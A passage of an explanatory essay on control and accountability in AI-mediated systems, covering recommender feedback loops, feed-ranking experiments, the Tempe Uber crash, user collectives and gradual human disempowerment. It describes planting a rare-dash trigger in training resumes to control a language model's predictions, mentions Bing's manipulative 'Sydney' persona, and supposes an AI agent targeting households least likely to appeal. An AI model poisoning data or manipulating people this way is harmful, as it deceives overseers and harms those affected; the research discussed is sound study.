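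Weng and colleagues then added a step that moved less popular venues up the list. This more than halved the number of lost venues under every algorithm and reduced segregation under three of the four, though it also reduced accuracy modestly. In the simulation, the company could have avoided most of the damage and kept much of the recommender's benefit.

### When checking benefits everyone except the checker

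People can also end up with a result they don't want even when they understand what is happening. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to study whether people check the work they delegate to AI. A person who finds the output good enough will probably keep delegating, and may change her approach only after it has failed. That can be sensible for her, but if everyone else does the same without agreed standards, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves them all worse off.

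Suppose ten caseworkers each use AI to write one summary for a shared file. Checking a summary takes time that the caseworker values at 3 points. It also keeps errors out of the file, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten, including her. If everyone checks, each gains 10 points and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If nobody checks, they all get nothing. But whatever the others do, each caseworker is 2 points better off if she skips her own check, since she saves 3 points and loses only 1. So nobody checks, and each misses out on 7 points. If the vendor trains the next model on the file, that model will learn from the errors too.

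Hila argues that such habits can become locked in, borrowing the economist Brian Arthur's idea that an inferior technology can survive because so many people already use it. Once most caseworkers skip the checks, their manager may come to expect the number of claims they get through, and anyone who starts checking again will look slow.

As remedies, Hila suggests communication and institutional rules that commit people to a standard. In the example, the manager could inspect one summary in ten and deduct 30 points for each unchecked one she finds. Skipping a check would then bring an average penalty of 3 points and a gain of only 2, so checking would be the better choice.

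Hila's model is theoretical, and whether people face this dilemma depends on whom the errors harm. A programmer whose own software would crash has good reason to check the code AI wrote for her. The dilemma is more likely when the errors harm colleagues, or claimants who never see the file.

### Are the results built in?

Critics could object that the results of these models are built into their assumptions. If a modeller makes simulated people prefer popular dishes, those dishes will become more popular. Pedreschi and colleagues themselves say that simulations depend on strong assumptions, and that the choice of settings may rule out unexpected results.

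The objection is partly right. Suppose the noodle app's customers avoid popular dishes, so that p = 0.4 − 0.5θ. Retraining then settles at about 0.27 and the dish never takes off, so the earlier growth in popularity came from assuming that customers like popular dishes. But the system with the lowest error would predict about 0.33, which puts more people off and cuts orders to 24 percent. That again makes customers easier to predict, so the reward for predictability did not depend on that assumption.

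The city simulations' assumptions didn't determine all of their findings either. Within the same simulated New York, one algorithm concentrated visits and another spread them out. Weng and colleagues compared retraining with no retraining under otherwise identical rules. Their results show what retraining does if people behave roughly as the model assumes, but not whether people actually behave that way.

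Evidence from real platforms is thinner and doesn't always agree. The diversity paradox, for example, doesn't always hold. Weng and colleagues note that a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse, with less variety for each listener and more across all listeners. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter showed some users posts in reverse chronological order and others a personalised feed. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more from it than left-wing ones.

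Experiments like these show that recommendations affect people, but they don't follow the feedback loop. To follow it, researchers would need to know what the platform recommended in each round, how people responded, and how the platform used those responses in retraining. Platforms rarely share such data. According to Mauro and colleagues, no outside researchers had yet been able to study the effects of location recommenders experimentally.

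Critics also argue that people can change real feedback loops. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which predictive policing software kept sending officers back to the districts where they had already reported the most crime, much as the fraud score kept sending caseworkers north. Ensign and colleagues corrected this by making the software less likely to send officers back to a district as reports from it came in. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The benefits office could train its model on a random sample of claims.

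This defeats the claim that the loop is in control, at least if control means bringing about results that fit one's purposes, since a loop has no purposes. The loop can determine the outcome only while the people who could change it don't notice, don't care or can't agree. They can easily fail to notice, because the predictions look perfect at a stable point. But once the food app's managers learn that their prediction has doubled the orders, leaving the result in place is their choice.

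Most people in a loop don't have that choice. A driver in Leonia who stayed on the highway would have made no difference to the jam, and a caseworker who checks her own summary can't make the other nine check theirs. Only someone who can set the target, the ranking or the rules for retraining can change the result, which is why Pedreschi and colleagues ask who owns the "means of recommendation".

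## The view that owners and deployers steer

On this view, people control coupled systems, but owners, developers and deployers usually have more control than users because they choose the objective, the defaults, the data and the terms of use.

The minister chose the benefits office's savings target, and a manager decided that a score of 19 or 20 should stop a payment automatically. The vendor chose to record every uninvestigated claim as honest, and it wrote a contract that obliges the office to accept each new version of the model. A caseworker who overrides a score can protect one family's rent, but the manager could protect every honest family with a score of 19 by changing one number in the rule.

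Those who hold this view claim that owners' choices affect what other people do more than anyone else's choices do. They don't have to believe that owners foresee or intend every result. Researchers can test part of the claim by changing an algorithm and measuring how people respond.

### How far a firm can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change it could cause in people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

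P = max over f in F of [ average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] ]

U is the set of people, and F is the set of changes the firm could make. z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do after change f. dist is the distance between the two, and E averages over chance.

Suppose every caseworker suspends ten claims a week, and the vendor could make either of two changes. Showing high scores in red would lead half the caseworkers to suspend twelve and leave the rest at ten, an average change of one. Moving the score to the top of the file would lead the half who trust it to suspend fourteen and the half who resent it to suspend six, an average change of four. The vendor's performative power over suspensions is the larger of the two averages, four, even though the second change would leave the office's total unchanged.

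Performative power measures influence rather than control. An investigator can use it without knowing what the firm wants or whether the firm succeeds, which makes it practical for outsiders. But a firm could score highly and still be unable to push people in the direction it prefers.

Firms have a reason to want performative power. The noodle app from the last section could learn what its customers do, or it could steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can reduce a firm's average error by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most the error can change when the data shift by one unit. A firm with almost no performative power would therefore gain little from steering, and might as well just learn what its customers do.

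In their model, people's alternatives limit a firm's power over them. Suppose a video maker earns £100 a week when a site recommends her, and could earn £70 elsewhere. She will spend at most £30 worth of effort a week on changing her videos to suit the site's algorithm. The most a new algorithm could do is move her from £30 worth of changes in one direction to £30 worth in another, so the site's power over her can't exceed £60. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always pick the better one, each firm's power can fall to zero, but it returns if the firms collude.

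Real customers don't switch that easily, and some people can't switch at all. A household can't take its housing support claim to a rival benefits office, so on this account a public agency resembles a monopolist.

### Moving a search result down one place

P is the largest effect that any change by a firm could have, so it is at least as large as the effect of any one change. An outsider can therefore estimate a minimum for a search engine's power by rearranging its results and measuring the effect.

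In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to measure how the arrangement of search results affects clicks. Each time one of their 85 participants searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random, and showed it. The study recorded 56,971 clicks in five months, almost all on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the click rate of Google's top result fell from 43 to 24 percent. When it swapped the first and third, the top result lost more than half its clicks.

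Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than the others did, so people weren't choosing by position alone. The participants may not be typical, because the researchers had contacted them personally, but the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data when a result dropped two places.

The Commission needed such figures because in 2017 it fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had pushed rival services down the results and put its own in eye-catching boxes. On the small share of searches that normally show such a box, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that moving the top result down one place while also adding ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 66 percent. No user had agreed to this or could easily have noticed it, which makes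 the case good evidence for the view that owners steer. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024, so a regulator could also steer the owner, though this took years.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Critics accuse the owners of social media of changing what people think as well as what they click. The evidence for that is weaker.

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics experiment on its platforms. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge and polarization had not changed significantly.

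Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for three months, which cut the share of such content from about 54 to 36 percent. None of eight measures of attitudes, such as extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably, and the study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users also partly undid the change, because they became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. (Meta's staff worked on the study, but the company could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.)

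These results rule out the idea that whoever ranks a feed can change voters' opinions at will. Ranking may still have smaller effects, or may have had effects before the experiment began.

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to test its features and rarely get it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), but two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, went ahead without the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in November 2025, used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds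 and added more of them to other people's feeds.

People who saw fewer of these posts ended up about two degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group. People who saw more became about two and a half degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of the long-run trend in American polarization, although the first estimate is imprecise and could be close to zero. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Reposts, likes and time on the site did not change significantly, so a platform might be able to reduce this hostility without losing much engagement.

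In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed as X had built it. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic one or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

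The likely reason is that the algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and would keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed. This would also help explain why the Facebook and Instagram studies found no effect, since turning off an algorithmic feed doesn't undo the changes it has already made to whom people follow. But part of the gap could exist because the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

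Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility to the other party, but Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility by targeting it directly. X's owner could therefore change users' hostility, even though X's algorithm wasn't detectably doing so in 2023, and performative power concerns what a firm could do. Whether anyone at X intended the conservative shift is a separate question. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

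### Deciding what a user means

The developer of a chatbot also has to decide how it should interpret requests. Suppose a caseworker tells a chatbot to cut a suspension letter to one page. A chatbot trained to follow instructions literally may delete the paragraph about how to appeal, while one trained to serve what the caseworker cares about may keep that paragraph and cut something else, or ask her first.

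OpenAI makes a choice of this kind in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, updated in October 2026. Under the spec, models should look past the literal wording of a request to what the person wants, within limits that OpenAI sets and users can't override.

The caseworker chooses what to type, but OpenAI decides what the model should infer from her words, how confidently it should infer it, and which requests it should refuse whatever she meant. That may well serve her better than literal obedience would. Still, a few people at one company choose a default for everyone who uses the model, and most users will never read the document. The feed experiments can't show how much such a choice changes users' own decisions. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people models trained on different versions of the document and compare what they do.

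### Who was punished for the crash in Tempe

Even if owners steer, they may not take the blame when things go wrong. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame and so shields the organisation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the car failed.

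The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's developers hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

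Some months earlier, the company had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars. It had cameras in the cabins but rarely checked the recordings, and the investigators judged its safety culture inadequate.

Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

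In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

She could have prevented the death by doing her job, which makes this a harder case than that of the caseworker whose name appears on an automatic suspension. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that nearly always works, a job people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone down. Both she and the company had some control over what happened, but only she received a criminal sentence.

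### Matching control with accountability

Grote, Parker and Crowston argue in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* that the same parties should have both control and accountability. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability gives them a reason to. By their definition, people have control when they understand what a system is doing and can predict and influence it. People are accountable when they have to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

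Control over a decision and accountability for it can lie with different parties. A caseworker may have to answer for a suspension she couldn't stop, so she has the motive to prevent it but not the means. A vendor may have the means to prevent wrongful suspensions but never have to answer for them. Both problems occur together when whoever has control passes the accountability to someone who doesn't, for example by writing "the caseworker is responsible for all decisions" into the contract.

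Who should answer for an AI system's results depends on how much the system learns and changes by itself. If it is simple enough for users to understand and correct, the users should answer for the results, and the developers for giving them the tools to do this. If it is too complex for users to follow, the developers should answer for the results instead, and they can freeze the model once it is accurate enough so that it stops changing in use. Even with the most opaque systems, developers can restrict the conditions of use, for example by allowing face recognition only on well-lit photographs. If senior managers push developers to build a system that the developers can't control, the managers should answer for it.

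In the Tempe crash, this would leave Vasquez accountable for watching the road, the engineers for omitting a category of pedestrian from the software, and Uber's managers for putting only one operator in the car.

Grote and colleagues recommend that developers, users and their managers negotiate these duties together throughout the life of a system, and look for arrangements that benefit everyone. A vendor might accept more liability, for instance, if a more transparent model led to fewer errors and lawsuits. But a vendor with a strong position and a favourable contract may see no reason to negotiate. Claimants don't take part directly in these negotiations either, and their interests count only indirectly in the theory.

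### Developers who can't predict their own systems

Grote and colleagues also offer an objection to the view that owners steer, which is that developers, too, can lose control of systems that learn. After Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly responded by blocking the category. Outsiders could not tell whether its engineers could not find a better solution or had not been given the resources to look for one.

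Under the strict definition from the first section, control requires the ability to reach a chosen goal dependably. An owner who can't predict what a model will do lacks that kind of control over individual results, even with enormous influence over the model's outputs as a whole.

The owner still decides whether to release the model, for what purpose, and with what limits, and can choose a more predictable model instead. Grote and colleagues describe teams building conversational software for Amazon's Alexa that mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models, partly to keep conversations socially acceptable. So unpredictability weakens the claim that owners get the results they want, but it gives them little excuse to avoid accountability, since releasing an unpredictable system was also a choice.

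### When users coordinate

Owners depend on data that other people supply and can change. One person acting alone makes almost no difference. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how many people must act together to have an effect.

In their basic model, a fraction α of users form a collective. They agree to add a signal to their data, such as an unusual symbol, and to pair it with a label they want the firm's model to learn. The collective's success, S, is the share of people who would receive that label if they used the signal. Against a firm that learns perfectly from its data,

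S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is how often the signal appears in ordinary data, and Δ (at most 1) measures how strongly those ordinary cases favour some other label.

A collective can be smaller when its signal is rarer among other users. If one user in a thousand joins and one ordinary user in ten thousand has the signal by chance, the collective succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, even if Δ is 1. Among 10,000 users, ten members and only about one outsider have the signal, so nearly everything the model learns about it comes from the collective.

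The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tags each resume with IT skills. They put a rare type of dash after every twentieth word in some of the training resumes and changed those resumes' labels to a skill they chose. Altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 resumes was enough to control what the model predicted for new resumes containing the dash.

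When they changed only the text and not the labels, they needed about a tenth of the resumes that already had the target skill, and they couldn't reliably control the model's top prediction. In the benefits office, caseworkers supply the labels through their decisions, while claimants can change only what they write on the form, so a group of caseworkers would have much more leverage than a group of claimants of the same size.

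*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses experiments with an industrial-scale music recommender to show that fans could get a song recommended more often if enough of them added it to their playlists. Larger platforms may even be easier to influence. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that the same share of users on a larger platform is a larger group, which can pool more data to work out the best strategy.

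Organising such a group is harder than the small percentages suggest. If a user gives up 0.3 units of benefit by joining, and people who stay out get half of the collective's success, S, joining is worthwhile only once S is above 0.6. Until then, early members lose out unless somebody pays them. Groups can also interfere with each other. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, note that real movements tend to split into several groups with different sizes and strategies. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found in one set of experiments that a group with nearly complete success by itself could fall to about 25 percent when a second group was active.

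The basic model also assumes that the firm trains on whatever data it receives. A platform that noticed the dashes could delete them from every resume before training, or ban them in its terms of use. The freelancers would then have to find another signal and persuade everyone to adopt it.

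## The view that people are gradually losing influence over institutions

Some researchers fear that people will gradually lose influence over companies, governments and culture as AI takes over their work. They think people have a good deal of control today largely because institutions can't function without them. The freelancers who hid dashes in their resumes, for example, had leverage only because the platform trained its model on what they wrote. If the platform could train on resumes generated by another AI system, it could ignore the freelancers.

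Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. A country that hands its tax office to AI but could take it back within a year hasn't permanently lost control of it.

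### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's economies, states and cultures produce roughly what people want. They call this *alignment*, a word AI researchers more often use for individual AI systems. They don't claim that institutions are fair or satisfy everyone.

The second premise is that two things keep institutions aligned. *Explicit alignment* comes from deliberate acts, such as voting, passing laws, or refusing to buy from a company. *Implicit alignment* arises because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so must keep them alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part.

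The benefits office has both explicit and implicit controls. Explicitly, claimants can appeal and voters can replace the minister. The payments clerk who quietly held back suspensions for a week was an implicit control, because the office couldn't stop a payment without somebody willing to stop it. Claimants never had a right to his leniency, and they would lose that protection if the office automated his job. Nobody would record the loss, because nobody knew about the protection.

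The third premise is that replacing human participation with AI weakens both kinds of alignment. The fourth is that AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively than people do. A caseworker may pursue a savings target half-heartedly, but an AI agent with the same target might work out which households are least likely to appeal. The fifth is that institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in others. The conclusion is that people end up disempowered if these effects go far enough.

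### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. People mostly make things for other people, who buy them with their wages. Someone who wants a coffee can get one because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living.

If AI does the same work more cheaply, wages fall and people can buy less. Refusing to work also becomes a weaker threat. A strike doesn't hurt an employer that no longer needs the strikers, and a company that decent people refuse to work for can use AI instead.

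Firms can bring about this outcome without wanting it. A company that closely checks its AI's decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire instead of AI.

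People could lose influence over the economy even as they get richer. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while consumer spending doubles from 70 to 140. Everyone can buy twice as much, but consumers direct only 14 percent of the economy, down from 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It would become *absolute* if people could no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

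### Culture

Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. People also deliberately shape culture through teaching and criticism.

AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and they may come to make up much of the audience as well. An idea could then spread because AI systems easily reproduce it, whether or not its human followers survive. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, could take on a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

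Sydney did little harm and spread partly because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can do without people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that even if AI produces most culture, people will still shape it as consumers as long as they have most of the money. If he is right, much of the argument about culture depends on the argument about the economy.

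### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make states more inclusive and responsive. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same might be true of a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies.

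Even dictators need police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

Elections could continue through all of this. Members of parliament would still vote, but AI would have drafted the bills and advised them on what the existing law meant. They would be much like the team leader who signs ninety suspensions in a morning. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become hard to reverse. Public deliberation comes to look slow, so governments delegate more to AI. Officials then lose the skills to challenge its decisions, much as Bainbridge's operators lost the skills to take over from a machine.

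### How one loss leads to another

These institutions may correct each other, with governments regulating companies and voters restraining governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can also carry harmful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Attempts to correct the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by sending everyone a monthly payment. The payments would replace the lost wages, but nearly everyone would then depend on the government, like the benefits office's claimants, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

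*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for public services, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, so it would need to come with protections for people's political power.

### No hostile AI and no sudden jump

On this view, people can lose influence over an institution even if no AI system deceives its makers and seizes power, as one does in many stories about AI catastrophe. Suppose the benefits office starts by letting AI draft letters. Two years later, AI decides the easy claims. Then managers drop most human checks, because a neighbouring office without such checks clears its claims in half the time. After ten years, nobody on the staff can process a claim by hand. When parliament changes the rules, the office can't apply the new ones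 without the vendor's help.

Every AI system in this story did what its managers asked, and each new version was only slightly better than the last. The managers also made sensible decisions, given their responsibilities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete at first with teams of people and AI rather than with AI alone, and that these teams' work could drift away from human values if the people in them had already lost some of their judgement.

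The argument depends on AI eventually doing nearly everything better or more cheaply than people. It doesn't require a sudden leap to that point, but if AI stops well short of it, institutions will still need people.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. In their account, feedback only speeds the decline, because each loss of influence makes the next more likely. But new technology has often provoked a backlash. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

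Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out to it. The outcome may vary between the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. Warnings about AI could also help prevent the predicted harms. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change the course of AI, perhaps before any such AI exists.

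Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and think people can still change course. But they worry that limits on AI cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them, and that countries that adopt them may fall behind others. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The critique makes a smooth, worldwide loss of influence less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a more turbulent process with the same result.

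Resistance also tends to rely on the leverage that people would be losing. When Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, they had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If the studios had not needed writers, they could have ignored the strike much more easily. This is a problem for Davidson's suggestion that, because the process is slow, people can mostly deal with it as it unfolds. They will understand it better later, as he says, but they may have less power to act on what they learn.

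### The view that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will become unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread over decades too, as organisations change their habits and regulators limit its use where mistakes are dangerous.

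Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people's work will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Factory workers made a similar change when they moved from making things by hand to supervising machines. On this view, competition often favours keeping AI under control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect serious harm from AI, including greater inequality and damage to democracy, but they think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

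Slow adoption gives people more time, but Kulveit and colleagues already assume gradual change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that a technology can have gradual effects and still be very different from earlier ones.

The prediction about jobs is a more direct challenge, since an institution that needs human supervisors still depends on people, though it may not depend on many. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person who must approve every AI decision usually ends up approving them without scrutiny, or else her employer loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers. If these let the benefits office replace 200 caseworkers with five auditors, the office would depend on only those five people. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address what happens when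 a government no longer needs soldiers.

Labour evidence so far gives only limited support to the premise that AI displaces people. In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was below 5 percent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted substantial job losses in a small number of occupations, such as copywriting and translation. AI may therefore be displacing people in particular occupations without yet reducing employment overall. Good figures today don't rule out the later stages of the argument, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The model shows how this could happen, but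 it isn't evidence that it will.

### Do rights work without leverage?

Even if AI ends up doing almost all the work, people could still be in charge if their votes changed governments, courts enforced their rights, and companies obeyed their owners. A shareholder, for example, doesn't have to work for a company to have a say in it. The argument therefore depends on whether formal rights remain effective once institutions no longer rely on the people who hold those rights.

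Benefits offices are some evidence that institutions can keep serving people whose labour they don't need. They pay the rent of retired people and people too ill to work, although neither the offices nor the economy needs their labour. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that some cognitively disabled people could not earn close to the minimum wage in an open market, and argues that sufficiently capable AI would put everyone in a similar position. Many countries already support people in that position and let them vote.

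Defenders of the argument can reply that these people live among workers whose work the state needs. Workers expect to grow old, and they have parents and children who can't support themselves, so they vote for pensions and disability benefits. Nobody has seen a state in which almost no one's work is needed. People can also be looked after without having influence, since a government might house and feed everyone generously while ignoring what they think about everything else.

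People don't always have influence over the institutions that need them. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* defines people as empowered if they have a say in the political order of their state, and gives serfs in the Russian Empire as an example of people who weren't. The empire still depended heavily on the serfs' labour. Dependence can give people leverage, but they also need to be able to organise and use it.

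Rentier states are the best evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though many of them had weak political rights before they had oil money. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that rights may be sturdier if people secure them before the money arrives. However, Norway still needs its workers and taxpayers, so its example can't show whether those rights would last if it stopped needing them.

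Ownership is also a formal right, and Davidson thinks it would hold. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, so power would probably become concentrated rather than be lost by everyone. He can imagine everyone losing power even if technical alignment is solved, but guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He doesn't see why the few people running the leading countries and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with honest AI advisers warning them.

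David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is less confident about ownership. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points out that kings once owned everything and held absolute power, yet became figureheads. This is a good example of people keeping a formal position but losing the power that came with it, although the kings lost theirs to other people. In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant admits to knowing very little about what the companies they own shares in are doing. Another replies that companies still mostly serve their shareholders' interests. That may be because courts, regulators and rival investors monitor companies on shareholders' behalf, and according to the argument, AI will take over much of that work too.

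Davidson's outcome wouldn't be much better for most people, since they would lose their influence whether it went to a small elite or to nobody. But the difference would matter a great deal for how to respond, because the members of an elite can be identified and made to negotiate, at least while they still need something from everyone else.

### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these figures would measure how much AI has replaced people, but not whether institutions still do what people want. AI could make 90 percent of a company's decisions and still do what the company's customers and owners want. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even increase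 people's effective control, because the AI may be better than they are at getting them what they want.

A better measure of people's influence is whether institutions still respond when people change their minds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, and suggests that studies following the same systems over time might detect it early. Researchers could compare governments that come to rely on revenue from AI with similar governments that don't. Evidence that the first group had begun to ignore election results and court rulings, or cut services that voters wanted to keep, would support the argument. If their citizens kept as much influence as before, particularly where few people still had paid work, that would count against it.

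Researchers could also study what happens when people try to take a task back from AI. The benefits office could process one month's claims each year without AI, as a drill. If the staff managed it at a cost the public would accept, the office could still do without the vendor. If the drill took longer every year until managers cancelled it as too expensive, claimants would have good reason to worry, even if every payment still arrived on time.

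## How to measure who determined an outcome

An annual drill could show whether the benefits office can still work without the vendor, but not who determined that one family lost its rent money in March or who determines most of the office's suspensions. The six views disagree partly because their supporters measure different things, and a good measure of one of these things can be a poor measure of another.

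To compare the measures, suppose the vendor's model recommends suspending or paying each of 1,000 borderline claims instead of scoring them. It recommends suspending half, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

### How much the AI system leaves open

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to quantify the caseworker's contribution. They measure how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows everything the automated system did. In their model, only the person can account for that uncertainty, so they treat it as her share of causal responsibility, though a large share doesn't mean she deserves blame.

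They measure uncertainty by its *entropy*, in units called bits. Learning that a fair coin has landed heads gives you one bit of information. Learning of an event that had one chance in four gives you two bits, and one chance in eight gives you three, because each halving of the probability adds a bit. Entropy is the average number of bits you get from learning the result:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

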